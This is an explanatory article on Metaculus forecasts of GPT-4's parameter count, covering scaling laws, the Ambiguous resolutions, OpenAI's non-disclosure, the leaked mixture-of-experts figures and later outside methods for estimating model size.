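# Metaculus forecasts of GPT-4's parameter count and how they resolved

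## The first question, 2020 to 2022

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. Before the release, users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions about future events, forecast its size in parameters. The first of the site's two questions, *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020), ended with a median forecast of about 3.6 trillion. The second, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have*, ended with a median of about 1.77 trillion. Metaculus resolved both as Ambiguous, the result it gives when it cannot settle a question under the question's written rules.

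Metaculus ended its first question ten weeks before GPT-4 came out, when OpenAI had not yet announced the model, so the outcome can't be explained by OpenAI not disclosing the parameter count at release. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), published a month after the release, described a betting market on GPT-4 that was in trouble for that reason.

### What the number counts

A parameter is one of the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. In a language model, training changes these numbers a little at a time until the model gets good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

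Anyone can roughly recompute the parameter count of GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, from its design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, lists 96 layers and a width of 12,288. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for networks of this kind, which is to multiply 12 by the number of layers and by the square of the width. For GPT-3 that comes to about 174 billion. The published figure is 175 billion, and most of the difference is the table that converts tokens into numbers, which the rule leaves out.

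GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token it processes, so its parameter count determines how much compute each token takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, floating-point operations (FLOP).

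A mixture of experts breaks that link because each token passes through only a few of the model's many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A hypothetical model might have ten experts of 10 billion parameters each, plus 5 billion parameters that every token uses. If each token passes through two experts, the model has 105 billion total parameters but only 25 billion active ones, and the computation per token depends on the active count. A developer can therefore add experts to raise the total without adding much training computation per token. Either figure could fairly be given as the model's parameter count, though they differ by a factor of about four.

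People writing about GPT-3 distinguished dense models from sparse ones, which use only part of their network at a time. Brown and colleagues claimed a tenfold lead over any earlier "non-sparse" model, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called GPT-3 the largest known dense language model. The distinction also mattered on Metaculus. The forecaster Matthew Barnett's question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (2020) set no density condition in its title, and it resolved Yes in March 2022. Ten months later, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) added that condition, and its forecasters at one point put the chance at 28%. The title of the first GPT-4 question referred to "parameters" without specifying a dense model.

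### How a Metaculus question works

Both GPT-4 questions were numeric range questions, on which forecasters submit a probability distribution over a range. They do this by setting the position and width of a bell-shaped curve, or of several curves added together. If a bound of the range is open, they can also put probability beyond it. Metaculus computes a community prediction based on the median of the forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and displays its median and its 25th and 75th percentiles. Half of the probability lies between those two percentiles, in the interquartile range. Forecasters can revise their entries until the question closes, which may be long before it resolves.

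Metaculus administrators resolve each question using its resolution criteria, the written rules on what evidence settles the question and how. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. In simple cases, an administrator takes the figure from a named source. For example, a question on US jobless claims in July 2021 resolved as 395 thousand because the source reported that number. If the true value falls outside an open bound, the question resolves as above or below that bound, which is also a valid, scored result.

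Since April 2023, Metaculus has had two labels for questions that have no proper result. "Ambiguous" covers cases where the facts are unclear or unpublished. "Annulled" covers cases where the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. One assumption Metaculus warns question writers about is that an organisation will provide information about an event. Before April 2023, Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for both kinds of case, so the label on a question that resolved in January 2023 doesn't show which kind it was. Forecasters get no score under either label.

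Parameter counts can suit this format. Metaculus' *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao* (2022) resolved normally, at 1,750 billion, well below the community's median forecast of 4,431 billion.

### Why forecasters cared about size in 2020

Brown and colleagues traced the growth of language models from 100 million parameters in 2018, through 1.5 billion in OpenAI's GPT-2, to 17 billion in early 2020. GPT-3 then reached 175 billion, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It could also do things that GPT-2 mostly could not, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in its input. This ability improved steadily with size across the eight models that the team trained, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters.

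The theoretical support came from Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained many language models, varying their size, the amount of text and the amount of compute, and measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. Loss fell along smooth power laws. With enough data, it was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5%. By the same formula, a hundredfold increase would cut it by about 30%.

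The group's more relevant result for forecasting GPT-4's size was how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. At OpenAI, Brown and colleagues cited this analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. Brown and colleagues also reported that loss followed the power law, with only slight deviation, over two further orders of magnitude of compute.

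If GPT-4 repeated the roughly hundredfold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, it would have 17.5 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase would give it 1.75 trillion. Under the 0.73 exponent, the tenfold increase would require about 23 times GPT-3's training compute, and the hundredfold increase about 550 times. A lab that followed the same scaling rule with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would train a model with about 5 trillion parameters.

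Many people expected increases of this size. On 28 July 2020, a week after the Metaculus question opened, Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* carried an essay by Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, who thought GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, stressed that GPT-3's vast increase in size had not run into the diminishing returns that many had predicted. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), several researchers at a workshop thought the gains would continue in models much larger than GPT-3. Metaculus already had a question on the largest model that anyone would train before 2030, *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020), which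 had opened in June 2020.

The scaling laws supported a 17.5-trillion-parameter model less strongly than this enthusiasm suggests. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their equations must eventually conflict, because their recipe adds training text so slowly that, at some scale, the predicted loss is lower than that amount of text could support. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail there or earlier. A model ten times the size of GPT-3 would have 1.75 trillion parameters, already above the central estimate, and one a hundred times the size would be above the top of the error range.

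### The forecast

The question opened on 21 July 2020 and closed on 8 July 2021, with 110 forecasters. Its range ran from 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, to 50 trillion, and forecasters could place probability beyond either end. Metaculus shows this final community prediction, to which the last column adds a comparison with GPT-3:

| Point in the forecast | Parameters (billions) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
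|---|---|---|
| 2.3% of probability lies below | 175 | 1 |
| 25th percentile | 1,445 | 8 |
| Median | 3,596 | 21 |
| 75th percentile | 8,909 | 51 |
| 2.4% of probability lies above | 50,000 | 286 |

The median was therefore about twenty times GPT-3, closer to the tenfold step than to the hundredfold one. It was about two and a half times the 25th percentile, and the 75th percentile was about two and a half times the median, as one would expect from people thinking in multiples of GPT-3. Fitting a bell curve to these figures on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a 30% chance that GPT-4 would have fewer than 1.75 trillion parameters and a 12% chance that it would have more than 17.5 trillion, the number needed to repeat the last jump in full. Forecasters had some reason for restraint by the time the question closed. Google had announced a model with many times GPT-3's parameters, but in the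 nine months after Jones's essay nobody had publicised a project that used close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute.

The forecast was also wide, with the upper end of the interquartile range six times the lower end. Almost nobody expected a model smaller than GPT-3.

Under the scaling laws of Kaplan et al., a dense model with the median forecast of 3.6 trillion parameters would have needed about 63 times GPT-3's training compute, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forecasters could have predicted that size without expecting so much compute, because a mixture-of-experts model could reach the same total parameter count with much less.

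### An Ambiguous result before the release

Metaculus dates the Ambiguous result to 1 January 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 ten weeks later, on 14 March 2023, the release date used in *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*. OpenAI's choice to release GPT-4 without giving its size therefore did not end the first question.

The question most likely resolved Ambiguous because its deadline passed before GPT-4 was announced. A companion question, *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021), also resolved Ambiguous on 1 January 2023, even though it had run on a different schedule. It opened in June 2021 and closed that September, and its 37 forecasters gave a median date of 21 August 2022. The shared result on the first day of a year suggests that both questions' terms set that date as a cut-off.

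The type of resolution fits as well. When an event happens too late for a date question, Metaculus can resolve the question as later than its upper bound. It did this for a question on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster, which resolved as after 29 March 2022. Metaculus did not resolve Barnett's question this way, which suggests that its terms made it void if no announcement came in time. Both titles contain a condition, "if it is released" in one and "if GPT-4 is created" in the other, and forecasts cannot be scored if the condition is not met by the deadline. After April 2023, an administrator would probably have chosen "Annulled".

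All of this is inferred from dates, titles and the site's general practice. An administrator clearing out two stale questions on the same day would have left the same record. Either way, GPT-4 came too late for the question, and the 110 forecasters got no score. By then their forecast had been frozen for almost eighteen months, since 8 July 2021, so it could not reflect anything researchers learned about scaling after that date.

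## From new scaling laws to OpenAI's silence, 2022 to March 2023

In March 2022, eight months after the first question closed, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the London AI lab DeepMind revisited Kaplan and colleagues' advice on splitting training compute between a bigger model and more text. They found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that the two should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model and the training text each about 3.2 times larger, instead of putting most of the increase into the model. This finding made a dense GPT-4 with trillions of parameters look like a poor use of compute.

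### The Chinchilla result

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways. In one of them, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each, giving smaller models more text so that every run within a budget used the same compute. For each budget, they took the size with the lowest loss, which fell between the smallest and largest models, as the best. The best size grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.49. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, all well below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

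Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan and colleagues' training schedule. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters as a run goes on, and the model does best if this schedule ends when the training text does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so their loss figures for short runs were too high, which helped make extra parameters look more valuable than extra text. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

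To test the new rule, the team trained a model named Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60% and GPT-3 43.9%.

That was only one comparison at large scale, but the rule has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work that also found parameters and training tokens should grow roughly in proportion, though with fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. Developers sometimes exceed the ratio on purpose because a small model with extra training is cheap to run.

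The team's projections for dense models show how quickly the cost rises with size. The last column compares each with the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3:

| Parameters | Best training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion | 12 |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 trillion | 31 |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 11.0 trillion | 109 |
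| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 21.2 trillion | 403 |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 216.2 trillion | 41,000 |

By the same rule, a dense model with 3.6 trillion parameters, the first question's median, would need about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That is around 5,000 times GPT-3's compute, compared with 63 times under the older rule.

Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that mixture-of-experts models, such as the 1.7-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer, had already passed a trillion parameters with relatively little compute, although earlier research suggested that this advantage shrank in very large models. A forecaster who accepted the Chinchilla result could therefore expect GPT-4 to be either a dense model with a few hundred billion parameters or a mixture of experts with a trillion or more.

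### Altman's remarks and the 100-trillion rumour

In September 2021, before the Chinchilla result, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told an online meetup that GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3 but would use far more compute. About 250 people attended, most of them from the discussion forum LessWrong. No recording exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI* relied on a user's written summary, which was taken down at Altman's request. Another person complained that the summary misrepresented him. According to the summary, Altman also said that GPT-4 would handle only text, but the released model accepts images too. The summary is therefore weak evidence about the size of a model that was still eighteen months from release.

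At the same meetup, Altman said that OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters. That number came from *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, a Wired article published the month before. In it, Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, said he had learned from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have "about 100 trillion parameters" and would not be ready for several years. Feldman was promoting hardware for models with up to 120 trillion parameters, so he stood to gain commercially if people expected models of that size. Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need about four million times GPT-3's training compute.

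The writer Alberto Romero helped spread the 100 trillion figure, and later apologised for it in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. His September 2021 article stated the figure as fact in its headline and drew 100,000 views, mostly through Google. He didn't correct the claim in print until April 2022. Charts comparing a small GPT-3 with an enormous GPT-4 then circulated on social media, and they spread much further after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two of them together had about five million views.

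When an interviewer asked Altman about one of these charts in January 2023, he called it "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the chart on Twitter. Neither offered a correct figure.

### McAleese's estimate

In February 2023 Stephen McAleese tried to work out GPT-4's parameter count in *GPT-4 Predictions*, a LessWrong post. He estimated its training compute from the hardware OpenAI was likely to have, then looked up the best model size for that much compute in the Chinchilla tables.

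His compute estimate multiplied the number of chips by their speed and by the training time. He assumed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for between one and six months. For each chip he assumed 160 trillion operations per second, about half its theoretical maximum. The middle of each range, on a scale of multiples, is about 5,500 chips and two and a half months, or 6.35 million seconds:

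5,500 × (1.6 × 10¹⁴) × (6.35 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

McAleese's simulation gave a median of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute, with an interquartile range of 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴. He averaged the Chinchilla tables across the three methods, and the median falls between the averaged entries for 175 billion and 280 billion parameters. His best guess was 200 billion, which was consistent with Altman's reported remark.

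A question that Metaculus (2022) had opened on training compute later resolved at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By that figure, the compute estimate was about four times too low. McAleese's ranges allowed for that much, since 15,000 chips running for six months would perform 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, but his simulation implies only about a 5% chance of a total of 2.1 × 10²⁵ or more.

Correcting the compute would not have fixed McAleese's size estimate. For 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla rule gives a dense model of about 400 billion parameters, twice his guess. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* uses a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, more than four times the Chinchilla result. Most of the gap therefore came from his other assumption, that GPT-4 would be dense like OpenAI's earlier GPT models.

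He also underestimated the model's performance on MMLU, predicting a score of 78.9% on the assumption that it had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The blogger nostalgebraist had refused to make numerical predictions of this kind in *gpt-4 prediction*, arguing that nobody could make one that was "more than trivially informed". That was about right for the parameter count, which depended heavily on a design choice that OpenAI had not made public.

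### The second question opens

Metaculus' second question was how many billions of parameters GPT-4 would have if OpenAI announced it before 2025. Its number on the site, 14327, gives a rough date. Barnett's (2022) question about training compute, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*, is number 13787 and opened on 29 November 2022. A higher-numbered Metaculus question, *Will GPT-4 be updated to include training data*, refers to GPT-4 as already released. The parameter question was therefore probably created between late November 2022 and mid-March 2023. Barnett may have written it too, since its title begins with the same words as his.

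The new deadline gave OpenAI about two more years to announce the model, which removed the problem that had probably ended the first question. The range still started at 175 billion parameters, just below McAleese's 200 billion, but now ended at 10 trillion instead of 50 trillion, far below the rumoured 100 trillion. As before, the title did not specify total or active parameters, although the Chinchilla result had made a trillion-parameter model much more plausible as a mixture of experts than as a dense model.

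The median forecast from the 24 forecasters on Barnett's compute question was 3.89 billion petaFLOP, or 3.89 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is somewhat below McAleese's figure and almost exactly the Chinchilla table's figure for a model the size of GPT-3.

### A release without a parameter count

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page paper, the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. In it, OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of its design, along with the hardware and the amount of compute it had used, how it had put together the dataset and its training method. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

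OpenAI published far less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. It confirmed little more than that GPT-4 was a Transformer, like GPT-3, and that the training data included public and licensed material. It did describe how it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But it scaled the accompanying graph so that GPT-4's compute equaled 1, so readers could see the ratios between the models' compute but not the amounts.

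Some people tried to estimate GPT-4's size from that graph anyway. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined the graph with the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and estimated about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. Training a dense model of that size on that much data would take about 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a hundred times the value at which the Metaculus compute question resolved.

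OpenAI's staff presented the secrecy mainly as a commercial decision. Sutskever told The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*) that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more capable of causing harm. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. He similarly told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for*, that the company did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. His colleague Jakub Pachocki told Kahn that GPT-4's increased size seemed to be part of the reason for its better accuracy. This suggested that GPT-4 was larger than OpenAI's previous model, but not by how much.

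Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reported that many researchers were frustrated, but most of the complaints were not about the parameter count. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023), an executive at the software company Nomic AI, objected to the secrecy about training data. He argued that people need to know a model's biases to decide where not to use it, and can't know them without seeing the data. He also suspected that OpenAI wanted to make copyright lawsuits harder. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that OpenAI withheld the data for "pretty much the same reason we don't disclose the number of parameters".

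Other critics questioned whether the paper counted as research. Sasha Luccioni, a scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that she could not rely on results she was unable to verify or replicate. She also wanted to know the environmental impact of training. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, rejected the safety argument. He wrote that other groups with enough money could do the same work, so OpenAI was only protecting its place in the market.

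Some critics were more sympathetic. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, thought OpenAI had every right to keep its methods private but was setting a bad precedent. Jess Whittlestone, of the UK think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but didn't think individual companies should make such decisions alone. Sutskever accepted that OpenAI would learn more about its models if more people studied them, and said it gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. Such access lets researchers test how a model behaves but doesn't give them its parameter count.

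Forecasters needed GPT-4's parameter count to settle their predictions. Without it, the Polymarket betting market that Astral Codex Ten described, opened about a month before the model's release, was still unresolved in late April.

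## Leaks and outside estimates of GPT-4's size, 2023 to 2026

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor cited eight unnamed sources in reporting that the model had 1 trillion parameters, about six times as many as GPT-3. Two more detailed accounts in the summer of 2023 both put the total near 1.8 trillion. OpenAI did not confirm any of these figures.

### The leaks

In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. By his account it had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), other AI experts thought this was very likely true. One of them, Soumith Chintala, a founder of the machine learning library PyTorch, wrote that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were passing such information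 around but didn't want to say it out loud.

The fullest account came on 10 July 2023 from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. In the free part of *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote only that GPT-4 was sparse and "larger than 1 trillion parameters". They kept the details for paying subscribers, but readers soon posted summaries on Twitter and Pastebin. According to The Decoder's summary of the leaked details, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token. OpenAI had supposedly trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for around $63 million. The part that reads images added more parameters, which leaves some doubt about what the total should include.

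In March 2024 Nvidia referred to a 1.8-trillion-parameter model that it called "GPT-MoE" (mixture of experts). As a major supplier of AI chips, Nvidia may have known GPT-4's size directly. But the SemiAnalysis figure had been circulating for eight months by then, and Nvidia could have just repeated that figure.

The number of separate sources behind these reports is unclear. SemiAnalysis probably did not get the idea of a sparse GPT-4 from Hotz. In January 2023, before GPT-4's release, Patel published an article on how it would get past the limits of dense models. Patel and Wong say that this article already outlined the architecture, and that they gathered their information from many sources.

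The numbers, however, seem to have a common origin. Eight experts of 220 billion parameters total 1,760 billion, and 16 experts of 111 billion total 1,776 billion. Each token uses two of the smaller experts, which together have 222 billion parameters, and someone who heard that figure could easily have repeated it as the size of one expert. Both accounts also include the number 16, though Hotz thought it was the number of rounds over which GPT-4 improved its output. These discrepancies are what one would expect if the information had passed through several people. Together with Chintala's remark, they suggest that Hotz and SemiAnalysis should count as little more than one source. Semafor's figure may be separate, but it supports only the order of magnitude, since nobody would normally round 1.8 trillion to 1 trillion.

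### Checking the arithmetic

In a mixture of experts of this kind, the experts replace the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token on its own. All tokens still share the attention part, which relates each token to the ones before it. Other leaked summaries of the SemiAnalysis article put the shared part at about 55 billion parameters. The total and active counts are then:

Total: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 1.83 trillion

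Active: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 277 billion

GPT-4 would therefore use about 15% of its parameters for each token, which is still more than GPT-3 has in total.

The active count also allows a check on training compute, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (277 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The training compute implied by the leak is very close to the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Metaculus compute question resolved. A dense model with 1.83 trillion parameters would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the same text, so the leaked parameter count fits that compute figure only if GPT-4 is sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

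The match shows that the leaked numbers are consistent with each other, but it doesn't confirm them. The parameter and token counts come from the same source, and an error in one could offset an error in the other. The figure of 55 billion shared parameters adds even less support than it seems to, because anyone who knew the size of an expert could have calculated it without knowing anything else about GPT-4. In the standard Transformer design behind Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, the attention part of a layer has half as many parameters as the feed-forward part, and half of 111 billion is 55.5 billion. Leaving out the shared parameters would lower the active count to 222 billion and the compute to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also a reasonable match.

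Hotz's version can't be checked in the same way because, as The Decoder reported it, he did not say how many experts handle each token. The active count could be 220 billion with one expert or 440 billion with two. In Chintala's restatement, the experts were also trained on different kinds of data or tasks, which sounds more like eight linked models than one model that routes each token to two of 16 experts. The two accounts agree on the total parameter count, so a forecaster who needed only that number could ignore these differences, but they matter for estimating active parameters.

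### Why two outside estimates came out low

After the release, McAleese revised his estimate of GPT-4's size from 200 billion parameters to between 300 and 500 billion. He now had GPT-4's MMLU score, which he converted into a loss of about 1.85 per word using the scores of earlier models. He also used Epoch AI's estimate that training took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumed between 1 and 10 trillion training tokens. He then looked up which model size would fit these figures in the Chinchilla tables.

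McAleese was still assuming a dense model, so his method could not have produced the leaked total. An estimate that starts from compute gives the number of active parameters, and as an estimate of that number, his did fairly well. The bottom of his range is close to the leaked 277 billion, and most of the remaining gap is because 13 trillion training tokens is more than he allowed for. But he offered his range as the size of the whole model, and by the leaked figures it was about four to six times too low.

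Another argument, from an online forum, was that GPT-4 had to fit on one server because data moves much faster inside a server than between servers. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs (the chips that do the calculations), and eight of Nvidia's A100 chips have at most 640 gigabytes of memory in total. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that is room for 320 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice because the model also needs working memory.

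The weak point is the assumption that GPT-4 ran on a single server. According to the leaked details, OpenAI ran it on clusters of 128 GPUs, or the equivalent of 16 eight-GPU servers. Each server handled a different group of layers and passed its results to the next, while its eight GPUs divided up the calculations for each layer. Spread evenly, 1.83 trillion parameters come to about 114 billion per server, well within the memory limit. The leaked summary put the cost of running GPT-4 at three times that of GPT-3, partly because the larger clusters spent more time idle.

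Patel and Wong also used a hardware argument but drew a different conclusion. They reasoned that a chatbot has to write at least as fast as people read, and put reading speed at 8 tokens per second for an average reader and 33 for a very fast one. A dense model has to load all its parameters from memory for every token it writes. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips can read about 27 terabytes per second, so a dense model of that size could write at most 13 tokens per second. Allowing for overheads, they put the practical limit for a dense model on eight H100s at around 300 billion feed-forward parameters.

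Yet OpenAI was running GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100s and charging only $0.06 per thousand tokens. Someone who assumed a dense model would conclude that GPT-4 had fewer than 300 billion parameters. Patel and Wong believed, based on their sources, that it had more than a trillion, so they concluded that the model used only some of them for each token. Both conclusions fit the observed speed. Speed, like compute, depends mostly on the parameters used for each token, and the remaining parameters can be several times as numerous without noticeably affecting either.

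### Estimates from price, factual recall and memorised text

Researchers have since tried to infer the sizes of closed models more systematically. Most of this work concerns later models, including GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2024.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which produced 100 to 150 tokens per second. Erdil modelled how fast and cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, assuming each chip cost $3 an hour. Once he allowed for a profit margin, a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size fitted OpenAI's prices and speeds best. He put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two.

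Erdil's estimate cannot be used to check the leaks, because he started from the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 1 trillion, as Semafor reported, an eighth of that would be 125 billion. The method also depends on OpenAI's profit margin, which outsiders have to guess.

A second approach relies on what a model knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argued that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an isolated fact, such as the year a small museum opened. Earlier research had found that models store roughly two to four bits of such knowledge per parameter. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and put them to 89 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A wrong answer cost a point and a refusal cost nothing. The average score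 rose by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

GPT-4 scored 54.8%, which corresponds to roughly 670 billion parameters under the equation. Li's own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 666 billion. His 90% interval runs from 223 billion to 2.0 trillion, which includes both Semafor's figure and the leaked 1.8 trillion. Factual recall should reflect the total parameter count, unlike compute or speed. Among the mixture-of-experts models that Li tested, total parameters explained 79% of the variation in scores and active parameters 51%. In principle, this makes factual recall the best outside method for answering the question Metaculus asked.

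The estimates are fragile because an increase of about 4.4 percentage points in the score doubles the estimated size. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran Li's code and found that, contrary to his paper, it raised a model's score on a tier to zero whenever wrong answers pushed it below zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more, and so narrowed the gap between the scores of small and large models. As a result, a slightly higher score translated into a much larger estimated size. They also found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several people or places shared a name.

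Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5, a much newer OpenAI model, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The 90% interval widened from a factor of 3 in each direction to a factor of 5.7. Benjamin and Lawrence also doubted the new estimate, and took the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable. They gave no corrected figure for GPT-4. Its estimate may not have changed as much, since the estimate for the open model DeepSeek V3, which started at a similar 589 billion, fell only to 564 billion. DeepSeek V3 actually has 671 billion parameters.

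Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he and his AI tools had produced the whole project in about four days, and that for now the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He then revised the paper's scoring to stop deducting points for wrong answers, which makes the disputed step irrelevant. On the revised scale GPT-4 scores 68.6%, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters.

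The revised method still makes large errors on individual models. In Li's set, the model closest to GPT-4's leaked size is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. The method estimates 2.2 trillion when the model reasons before answering and 181 billion when it doesn't. An estimate of 620 billion for GPT-4 is therefore only weak evidence against the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated only a minimum size. He gave models short fragments from 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, and asked for the next word. Nearly every large model has seen these texts in training, so differences in how well models remember them should mostly reflect size. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense models of known size. When he left each model out in turn and predicted its size from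 the others, every prediction was within a factor of two, so he halved the curve's estimate to get a safe minimum. He also tested whether a model remembered the texts significantly better than each dense model did, which would suggest it was larger. His final figure is the higher of the two minimums.

For 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the minimum ranged from 11% to 86% of the true total. Nikolić concluded that nobody could determine the actual size of such a model from the minimum. He did not test the original GPT-4, and he left out GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version, because of its cost. He considered Li's scoring too dependent on tuned penalties, and price-based estimates too dependent on guesses about hardware and pricing.

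The three methods give very different pictures of GPT-4o:

| Method | Original GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Price and speed | Assumed to be 1.8 trillion | About 200 billion (100 to 400 billion) |
| Factual recall, first version | 666 billion (223 billion to 2.0 trillion) | 720 billion (241 billion to 2.1 trillion) |
| Factual recall, revised scoring | About 620 billion (190 billion to 2.0 trillion) | About 390 billion (120 billion to 1.2 trillion) |
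| Memorised text | Not tested | At least 111 billion |

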